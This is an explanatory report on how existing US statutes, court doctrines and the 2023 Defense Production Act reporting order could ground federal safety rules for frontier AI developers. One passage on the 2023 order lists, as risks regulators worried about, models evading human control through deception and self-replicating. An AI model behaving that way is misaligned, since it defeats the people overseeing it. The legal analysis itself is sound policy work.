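# Existing Federal Statutes That Could Support Frontier AI Safety Rules

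## What a federal agency needs before it can bind an AI developer

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for these companies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to meet transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit duties. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills, each of which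 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

Without such a law, presidents and agencies have turned to statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as wartime production, export control and consumer protection. Legal researchers were cataloguing these statutes by 2024, for example in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). How far each statute can support an AI rule depends on the same general principles of American law.

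### Why a president needs a statute

The standard case on presidential orders to private companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on new contracts. Federal mediation failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defense, since almost all weapons need steel. A few hours before the strike was to begin, he signed an executive order directing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer.

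The companies won, six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Truman's lawyers did not rely on a statute. Two statutes let the government take property under certain conditions, including the Defense Production Act, which President Biden later used for AI. But the government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and it called the Defense Production Act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected emergency seizures as a way to settle labor disputes.

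The only remaining source of authority was the Constitution, and the government pointed to the president's role as commander in chief and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The Court rejected both arguments. Truman had set a policy and prescribed how officials should carry it out, which is what Congress does when it passes a law. Black wrote that the Constitution gives that power to Congress alone "in both good and bad times."

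Judges now usually begin with a separate opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the same case. In that opinion, as reproduced by Open Casebook, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who ordered a developer to withhold a new model without citing a statute would at best be relying on the silence of Congress. Agencies have even less room because they have no constitutional powers of their own. A binding agency rule is unlawful without statutory authority, meaning power that an act of Congress gives to the agency or to the president.

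### Five ways the government can act

Government announcements about AI differ greatly in legal status, which determines whether a company has to comply, but news coverage often treats them all as "rules."

A statute is an act of Congress. It can create new duties for private companies, within the limits of the Constitution, and it remains in force until Congress repeals it or it expires on a date set in its text.

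An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. An order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. By custom, the White House budget office circulates a draft among interested agencies and the Justice Department reviews its legality, but there is no requirement to consult the public. A later president can generally revoke the order. Many orders instruct agencies to act, and the agencies must then find the legal authority to do so. Companies usually challenge an order by suing the officials who enforce it, as steel companies did when President Truman ordered the seizure of their mills in 1952.

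An agency rule, or regulation, binds everyone in the group it covers, such as all developers above a certain size. It has the force of law, but only within the power Congress delegated to the agency.

An agency can also issue an order to one company. In export control, the Commerce Department does this with an is-informed letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for a named export. Bullock and colleagues describe a letter of August 26, 2022, that required the chipmaker NVIDIA, effective immediately, to have a license to export certain chips to China and Russia. Such an order is fast, but it does not bind competitors unless they receive letters too, and the agency still needs a statute that authorizes it.

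Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), agencies can issue and withdraw guidance quickly because it generally binds nobody. But courts consider a document's effect, whatever the agency calls it. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review an Environmental Protection Agency document on mining permits because it required nothing of companies and state authorities could ignore it. The same court did review the agency's guidance on air-pollution monitoring, despite a disclaimer that it was not binding, because state permitting authorities had to act on it. An agency that published "recommended" safety tests for AI models and then penalized companies for skipping them would risk a similar lawsuit.

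### How an agency makes a rule

The ordinary procedure, called notice and comment, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code.

Suppose the Commerce Department wanted every frontier developer to report its safety test results quarterly. It would first publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that cited its legal authority and included either the text of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Interested parties could then submit data, views and arguments in writing. The department would have to consider these comments and include a statement of the rule's basis and purpose in the final rule. The rule could normally take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

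The notice has to cite the legal authority, so developers would know from the start which statute the department was relying on. They could dispute that choice in their comments and, if the department issued the rule anyway, in court.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not require notice and comment for guidance. It also exempts matters involving a military or foreign affairs function, and public loans, grants, benefits and contracts, though other laws may impose their own procedures in those areas. An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it finds that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it must publish its reasons with the rule. An administration that wants to act quickly therefore has some incentive to regulate AI through export controls or federal purchasing, even where a general rule would reach more developers.

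An agency must generally use the same procedure to repeal a rule as it used to issue it, according to a summary of the regulatory process by Harvard's environmental and energy law program (Harvard EELP, 2025). A rule that went through notice and comment will therefore usually stand until the agency has gone through notice and comment again, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order in a day.

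### What a court checks

A company that objects to a final rule can ask a federal court to set it aside. The grounds appear in the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011) section. Apart from violations of the Constitution, three are especially relevant here:

- The agency had no authority. If a statute lets an agency collect information and the agency uses it to require approval before a model's release, the rule goes beyond what Congress granted.
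- The agency skipped a required step, for instance by issuing a binding rule without taking comments and without good cause.
- The agency reasoned poorly. The legal phrase is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion." A rule might fail on this ground if it covered only models above some amount of training computation and the agency never explained the number.

If a court strikes down a rule because of faulty procedure or reasoning, the agency can often fix the problem and reissue the rule. A lack of authority is harder to fix, because the agency has to find another statute or wait for Congress to act. Most of the argument over using old statutes for AI is therefore about authority.

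When a statute was ambiguous, judges used to have to accept the interpretation in an agency's rules if it was reasonable, even if they would have read the statute differently. This approach was called the Chevron doctrine, after a 1984 case involving the oil company Chevron (Dewey and Jenks, 2024, *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Doctrine, Expands Power of Judiciary*).

The U.S. Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use their own judgment about what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view, which can be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but they are not bound by it. If the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave an agency discretion, the judge decides where that discretion ends and whether the agency reasoned properly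 within it. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law.

Since 2024, an agency has had to convince a judge that its reading of a statute is the best one, whereas before it only had to show that the reading was permissible. This matters for AI because many of the older statutes use general terms, such as "national defense" or "unfair" practices, that Congress chose long before frontier models existed. Rules should be easier to defend under statutes that expressly leave a decision to the president or an agency than under statutes that are merely vague, though how much easier will depend on the wording.

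The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine is another obstacle. It requires an agency that claims power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress.

### The five duties

Proposals for federal rules on frontier developers tend to include some combination of five duties. The following sections assess each statute against these duties.

1. Report on training and test results. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, told the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a model.
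2. Report incidents. The European Union's AI Act has a duty of this kind for serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, its definition for AI systems may not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly because harm to "property" appears to mean harm to physical objects.
3. Secure the model, and above all its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them and enough computing power can run the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained comparable promises about consumer data: Bullock and colleagues report that most of its data-security cases ended in settlements requiring specified security practices and outside audits.
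4. Submit to outside testing before release. One suggestion in the LawAI survey is a condition on federal funding that would bar a recipient from releasing a model from a very large training run until outside or government experts had certified it.
5. Delay or stop release when ordered. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September, which would give the government this power.

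A legal power can be narrower than it seems. The 2023 order, for instance, only required developers to report how they protected their model weights, so a developer with weak protections could have complied by describing them accurately.

### Two surveys from 2024

In a July 2024 LawAI survey, Bullock and colleagues asked how much of a regime they call "AI Oversight" the executive branch could establish without Congress. Under this regime, the government would track and license both the hardware for frontier AI and the creation of frontier systems, and would license the systems' dissemination. They concluded that the full regime "would almost certainly require new legislation," but listed statutes that might achieve parts of it, deliberately including some long shots, and ordered them by how relevant they seemed.

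| Authority, in the survey's order | What it allows | Likelihood of use for AI oversight, as judged in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collecting information from industry, prioritizing contracts, subsidizing production | In use; further use reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Requiring licenses for exports, including some software and data | In use; further use likely |
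| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Controlling transactions with foreign parties in a declared emergency | In use; further use possible |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down certain electronic devices in an emergency | Unlikely |
| Federal funding conditions | Attaching terms to contracts, and perhaps to grants | Reasonably likely |
| FTC Act | Acting against unfair or deceptive practices; studying industries | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
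| Foreign investment review | Reviewing foreign investments in US companies, which the president can block | Unlikely to be used directly |
| Atomic Energy Act | Restricting nuclear weapons information | Somewhat unlikely |
| Copyright and antitrust law | Affecting training data and cooperation between developers | Unlikely to be used directly |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws; controls on dangerous pathogens | Restricting weapons and the agents used to make them | Unlikely |

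Section 606(c) ranks high in the table because the survey groups the two emergency powers together, but Bullock and colleagues place it among the less promising authorities.

The entries near the bottom rely on readings of old statutes that are close to implausible. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, which a sufficiently capable model might work out from public sources. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the Energy Department could, in theory, require permits for models that fail certain safety criteria, but they expect free speech objections under the First Amendment. The biological weapons law lets the government sue to stop someone from "knowingly" assisting in the development of a weapon, but no court had applied it to a general-purpose technology that a third party might misuse. A copyright ruling that barred developers from using protected works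 might halt large training runs for a time, though Bullock and colleagues doubt that Congress would let the halt last.

The survey has two gaps relative to the five duties. It has no entry for the Consumer Product Safety Act or the laws on reporting cyber incidents. It also has no separate category for incident reporting, because its categories are tracking and licensing.

The other survey came out a month earlier, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. In 2020 the White House budget office had told agencies to list the statutes that gave them power over AI, but only the health department appears to have answered in detail. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, was written to fill that gap. It covers the White House,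 the Labor and Education Departments, and the housing and financial regulators, and makes more than 80 recommendations.

Most of these measures concern the use of AI in the wider economy, such as in hiring and lending. *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, July 2024) gives some examples. The budget office could require federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of American workers, to test automated employment systems before using them. Financial regulators could bring the largest cloud companies under Federal Reserve supervision. Such measures would reach a frontier developer only incidentally, for instance as a federal contractor. Klarman and Conner also conceded that the actions they proposed would not be enough by themselves.

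Both surveys describe the debate as of mid-2024, when the Biden administration was actively using existing powers. Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate the odds that a proposal would survive a lawsuit, because the outcome would depend too much on how an agency wrote and carried out the measure. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues finished their report before *Loper Bright*, though they expected the Supreme Court to limit or overturn *Chevron*. They had not analyzed the litigation risk of their recommendations, and they advised agencies to do so before acting on any of them.

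## How courts treat new rules built on old statutes

Broad wording in an old statute can support a new rule if a judge decides that the wording covers it. But when the major questions doctrine applies, the agency needs clear authorization from Congress, and broad wording is not enough.

The major questions doctrine has no precise definition, and judges have changed how they use it. According to *The Major Questions Doctrine*, a critical article in the California Law Review, it began as a limit on how far judges deferred to agencies. Lawyers now more often describe it as a presumption against the agency's power.

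### Four cases, 2021 to 2023

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court decision about tariffs, several justices reviewed the leading cases. Four recent ones, each of which the government lost six to three, show what tends to count against an agency.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted evictions across much of the country under the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which authorizes regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. The CDC reasoned that people who lost their homes would spread the virus. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court let evictions resume. The CDC had never claimed such a power before, its field was public health rather than housing, and nearly $50 billion was at stake.

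In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule that required large employers to make sure their workers, about 84 million people, were vaccinated or tested weekly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had based the rule on a 1970 statute about "safe and healthful working conditions." The majority saw OSHA's job as setting workplace safety standards, and the agency had never adopted a broad public health measure of this kind in half a century.

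*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first case in which a Supreme Court majority used the term "major questions doctrine." The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction." The agency had read this to cover a nationwide shift away from coal. The Court rejected that reading. It counted against the EPA that compliance would have cost billions of dollars, that the agency had relied on a little-used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to authorize a similar program.

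A 2003 statute lets the secretary of education "waive or modify" the rules of federal student aid in a national emergency. The Biden administration cited the pandemic and relied on this power to justify canceling $430 billion in student debt. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the power to modify rules did not authorize a program of that size.

Courts do uphold some very large rules. On the same day as the OSHA decision, the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of health care workers in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). The statute let the health department set safety requirements for health care facilities but didn't mention vaccines. However, the department regularly told these facilities what precautions their staff must take, and state vaccine requirements for health workers were already common.

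In his opinion in the tariff case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh drew four factors from such cases to help judges decide whether general wording clearly authorizes a major power.

1. Novelty. Judges are skeptical when an agency "claims to discover in a long-extant statute an unheralded power," as the Court put it in 2014.
2. Past readings. The Food and Drug Administration lost a case over tobacco in 2000 partly because it had told the public for years that it had no authority over tobacco.
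3. Expertise. A power far from the agency's usual work looks less like one that Congress meant to give it.
4. Wording. Judges doubt that Congress would place a great power in a vague or minor provision.

Cost is one factor courts consider when deciding whether a rule raises a major question. A judge who already doubts a rule because it is novel may doubt it more if Congress has refused to pass similar bills.

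### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. The president may then, among other things, "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and relied on those words to impose tariffs. The rates were 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and for a time 145% on most goods from China. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases.

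On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. IEEPA lists nine actions a president may take, from "investigate" to "prohibit," and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. Tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, expressly left open what else a president may do to regulate imports under IEEPA.

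Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part. He pointed out that no president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the law's half century. When Congress did delegate tariff powers, it did so explicitly and with strict limits, such as a maximum rate or a time limit. The sums involved were also far larger than those in the earlier cases. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion.

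The result was a Court in three camps, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes it.

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the president has no clear authorization |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
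| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs, and IEEPA is clear enough in any case |

Gorsuch and Barrett agreed on the outcome but understand the major questions doctrine differently. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, so an agency without a clear statement from Congress loses even if it has a strong argument from the ordinary meaning of the words. Barrett sees the doctrine as part of reading words in context. Her best-known example is a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. Two days at an amusement park would be fun, but few people would think the parent had agreed to it. Barrett accepts less obvious clues to what Congress meant, so an agency with a record of similar rules but no explicit text would probably have a better chance with her than with Gorsuch.

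Judges can also disagree about how the four factors apply. Kavanaugh thought all four favored the president, partly because President Nixon had relied on the same words in an earlier statute to defend a 10% tariff in 1971. Gorsuch applied the factors to the same facts and counted three against the president, conceding only that tariffs are within a president's expertise. Leske (2026), in the Administrative Law Review, argues that the doctrine does not lead to principled judgments about excessive delegation. The disagreement between Kavanaugh and Gorsuch, two of the doctrine's strongest supporters, gives that criticism some support.

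### Emergencies and foreign affairs

Without a new law, AI rules are likely to rest on emergency or security powers. In the tariff case, the government argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to either kind of power.

Roberts answered the argument about emergencies by quoting Justice Jackson's remark in the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Only three justices signed this passage, but the majority in *Biden v. Nebraska* had already rejected a nearly identical argument. A president who declared an emergency over AI would therefore still need a statute that clearly granted the power he wanted to use.

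It is less settled whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. The main argument for an exception comes from Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence in the Supreme Court case *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Court upheld a federal fund for telecommunications services, finding that Congress had given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and so had not delegated too much power. Kavanaugh agreed, and added that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security or foreign policy. He argued that Congress usually writes such laws broadly on purpose, because it wants the president to have flexibility to protect the country.

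Kavanaugh wrote that opinion only for himself, and the outcome did not depend on the point. In the tariff case, Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined him in making the same argument, noting that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute.

Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs, but on narrow grounds. The government had conceded that the president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so any such power had to come from Congress. Roberts did not decide how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs." Gorsuch came slightly closer to Kavanaugh's view, writing that the doctrine may have less force where the president and Congress both have constitutional authority, as they do over the armed forces.

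For a rule aimed abroad, such as a limit on sending AI models to a foreign rival, the votes are therefore less favorable to challengers than the result of the tariff case suggests. Kavanaugh's group would not apply the doctrine to such a rule, and Justice Elena Kagan and the two justices who joined her opinion have objected to the doctrine in earlier cases. Together, the two groups make up six of the nine justices. The government would still have to show that its reading of the statute is the best one, which it failed to do on tariffs.

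### A license for every frontier model

Suppose a Commerce Department rule bars companies from releasing a frontier model in the United States without a federal license. The department will test each model and can refuse the license if the results worry it. It cites as authority a 1950s statute, invented for this example, that lets it "regulate" trade in industrial products as the national defense requires. The rule would impose two of the five duties, outside testing before release and delay when ordered.

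A court would first ask whether the question is major. The Supreme Court has set no dollar threshold, but this question almost certainly qualifies. The department would decide whether some of the country's largest companies could sell their main product, and every business that builds on frontier models would have to wait for its decision. The question is also clearly politically significant, because Congress is debating whether to create this power.

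The department could still win if the statute clearly authorized the rule. The four factors give it little help.

**Novelty.** The statute is about seventy years old, and Congress wrote it with factories in mind. If the department has never licensed software under it, the case resembles OSHA's vaccine rule. The bills now before Congress that would let a regulator block dangerous models also weaken the department's case, because a developer's lawyers would argue that the bills would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The government could reply that Congress simply hasn't voted on these bills, whereas in *West Virginia* it had repeatedly and conspicuously refused to act. That distinction is fair, but it does not supply the missing authorization.

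**Past readings.** If the department claimed a licensing power now, the decades in which nobody had claimed one would count against it. Its case would be much weaker if an official had told a congressional committee that the department could not block a model, as the tobacco case shows.

**Expertise** is the department's best factor, provided that it employs people who know how to test AI models. A department that had to hire a whole staff to do so would look more like the CDC regulating housing. Even real expertise may not be enough, since Justice Gorsuch accepted that tariffs are within a president's area of responsibility and still voted against them.

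**Wording.** "Regulate" is a broad term in what would be a central provision of the statute, as it was in IEEPA. Gorsuch wrote that broad or general language in an important statute is often not enough to support an extraordinary power. The department would have a far stronger case if the text mentioned licenses, or let the department forbid the sale of a product until an official had approved it.

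The department would probably lose. It might lose even without the doctrine if a judge decided that a model is not an "industrial product." In Kavanaugh's account, the doctrine matters only if the agency would win on an ordinary reading of the text.

The 2024 survey *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* doubts that existing law could support a full licensing regime and argues that a program of such importance should not normally come from the executive branch alone. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) relies directly on the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference. It finds that no agency currently has authority to license models, so Congress would have to grant it to a new or existing one. It also recommends that Congress exempt model licensing from notice and comment so that the rules can keep pace with the technology.

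### A duty to report test results

Now suppose the department drops the license and only requires each frontier developer to send it safety test results every quarter. Developers can release whatever they like. The department relies on a different, equally old provision that lets it collect information from industry for the national defense.

The first difference is the rule's cost. A developer has to assemble documents it mostly already has, and its lawyers will worry about trade secrets, but it does not lose a product or a month of sales. A court could well find that the rule does not raise a major question. The department would then need only to show that its reading of the statute is the best one.

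The statute's wording is also much closer to what the department is doing than in the major questions cases, which involve general language and a specific power that the statute does not mention. This statute mentions the power to collect information. Test results are information, so a judge would not have to stretch the wording far to include them.

An agency's past use of a statute could help it defend a new rule in court. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes how the Commerce Department has used this power to survey particular industries, including the American AI sector in 1994. With that history, the department would not be claiming an unheralded power. It could also show some expertise, since it already reads technical reports from manufacturers.

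The reporting rule is legally safer, but a developer could still challenge it. The department's past surveys each covered an industry at one point in time, whereas quarterly reports would continue indefinitely. A judge might also ask why the department needs the information. If the department said it wanted the information to decide which models should be released to the public, the developer could argue that it was building a licensing system in stages.

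The details of the rule could also cause legal problems. Requiring a report thirty days before release would impose a short delay, but requiring developers to wait until the department had accepted the report would amount to a license, which the department would find harder to defend in court. The safest version would let a developer file its report and release the model on the same day.

The other duties fall between these two examples. Incident reports raise much the same questions as test reports. A duty to secure model weights would burden a developer more, because the developer would have to change how it runs its business and perhaps spend heavily to do so. The vaccine cases suggest that an agency could more easily defend such a duty if it already sets security standards for similar companies.

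### Is frontier AI a textbook major question?

Some analysts think the major questions doctrine could block federal AI rules, first because the technology is so important. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* describes the doctrine as a hidden threat to federal action on AI and cites *West Virginia v. EPA* as a warning. The age of the statutes is another reason. *Constitutional Collision*, by the law firm MBHB, suggests that a court may doubt that the 1914 law creating the Federal Trade Commission lets a federal agency displace a state's AI rules when the AI tool in question is a year old.

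The doctrine might cause difficulties even after Congress passes an AI law. Such a law would have to define a frontier model, and the definition would soon need changing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists the doctrine among the obstacles to updating regulatory definitions quickly. For example, if an agency widened its definition to cover many smaller developers, those developers might argue that Congress had never clearly authorized the agency to regulate them.

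The opposing argument is that judges look at the power an agency claims, not just the subject. The two vaccine rulings of 2022 support this. The two rules at issue dealt with the same disease and affected millions of workers, and the Court heard and decided the cases together. OSHA lost because it was doing something new, while the health department won because it was doing something close to its normal work. On this view, frontier AI is not a major question in itself. Requiring a federal license to release a model would raise one, but requiring a quarterly report probably would not. This seems the better reading of the cases, but even under it, a rule letting the government stop a release would be hard to defend.

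National security is a less certain way around the doctrine. The exception in Kavanaugh's 2025 opinion covers national security as well as foreign policy, and the government would surely quote it in defense of an AI rule. But when he applied the exception to tariffs, he stressed that they fall on foreign imports, not American-made goods. A license requirement for domestic release would mainly affect American companies selling to American customers. Gorsuch also warned that an exception for anything with effects abroad would be hard to contain. The Court applied the doctrine to climate change and the pandemic even though both, as he noted, were global problems, and it could do the same with AI.

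Export limits fit Kavanaugh's exception much better, but they may not satisfy Gorsuch. He quoted a scholar's view that the president has no independent power to regulate foreign commerce, which suggests he would still look for clear words from Congress.

A statute can be clear enough to support an AI rule without mentioning AI. Kavanaugh complained that Roberts was in effect insisting on "magic words" such as "tariff" or "duty." Gorsuch denied it, and said that "tax on imported goods" or any similarly clear phrase would have been enough. By the same reasoning, a statute that predates computers could support an AI rule if it named the kind of power the agency was using, such as requiring reports or licensing exports, and if its terms covered the model.

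## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order to report training runs

The Defense Production Act expressly lets the president require reports from private companies. In October 2023, President Biden relied on it to make AI developers tell the government about their largest training runs.

Congress passed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could get what the military needed from private industry. Presidents have since used it much more widely. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a policy brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, lists its use for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, synthetic fuel research, and supplies of ventilators and baby formula.

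### The three titles still in force

The act originally had seven parts, called titles. Congress has let four of them lapse.

Title I lets an agency put a priority rating on a contract. The company must then accept the contract and fill it ahead of its ordinary orders. Priority ratings are routine in defense purchasing. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) cites a government audit that counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. Title I also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the 2024 LawAI survey.

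Under Title III, the government can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defense. It could attach safety conditions to this aid, but the conditions would bind only the companies that accepted it.

Title VII contains the act's definitions, its expiry date and several powers. Section 705 lets the government collect information, and section 708 lets companies cooperate under government supervision without violating antitrust law.

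All three titles depend on the term "national defense," which Congress has repeatedly expanded. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy programs. The current definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), also includes energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be physical or "cyber-based."

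### The power to demand information

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the president require any person to submit reports and keep records. The president can also take sworn testimony and inspect the person's "premises or property." The president has discretion over what is "necessary or appropriate," but the information must serve the enforcement or administration of the act. In 2003, Congress added that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

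Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and make sure no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government cannot publish its answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but prison is a serious threat. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

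The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security still runs industry surveys like those described in the previous section. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the Commerce and Defense departments would survey roughly 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back 3D printing for defense.

### What the 2023 order required

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The requirement applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy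 or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

It is hard to know before training whether a model will have such abilities. The order also set thresholds based on computing power, which a developer can estimate in advance, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own.

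| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations used in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations used in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A cluster at the threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed.

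Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from tampering
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they protected the weights
- the results of red-team tests, and what the developer had done to meet its safety objectives.

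The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four risks: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim provision did not require developers to run the tests.

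### From a survey to a proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. On September 11, it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required regular reporting, and it gave the public 30 days to comment.

Under the proposal, developers and cluster owners would have reported each quarter on that quarter's activities and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Companies would also have had to answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

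The department deliberately linked these questions to national defense. Military contractors were already building AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know whether American companies would produce suitable models. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an attacker could disable or manipulate them. It wanted to prepare, too, for the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use such models to develop weapons.

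The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order. The rescission removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had already delegated that section's power to gather information to the department, so it could probably survey frontier developers again without a new presidential order, as long as section 705 remained in force.

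### Whether the order went beyond the act

No court ruled on whether the 2023 order was lawful. The LawAI survey found no lawsuit challenging it as of July 2024, and the order was revoked in January 2025.

The argument for the order starts with section 705, which expressly allows the president to require reports. A model that can automate cyberattacks plainly bears on homeland security and critical infrastructure. Critics at the time objected that the act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls both objections legally dubious. A duty to report does not restrict what a company may build, and section 705 does not mention emergencies.

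The LawAI survey concedes that the order was unusual. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush said that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on American businesses. But his statement is weak evidence of what the act means today, because Congress added the sentence about industry studies eleven years later.

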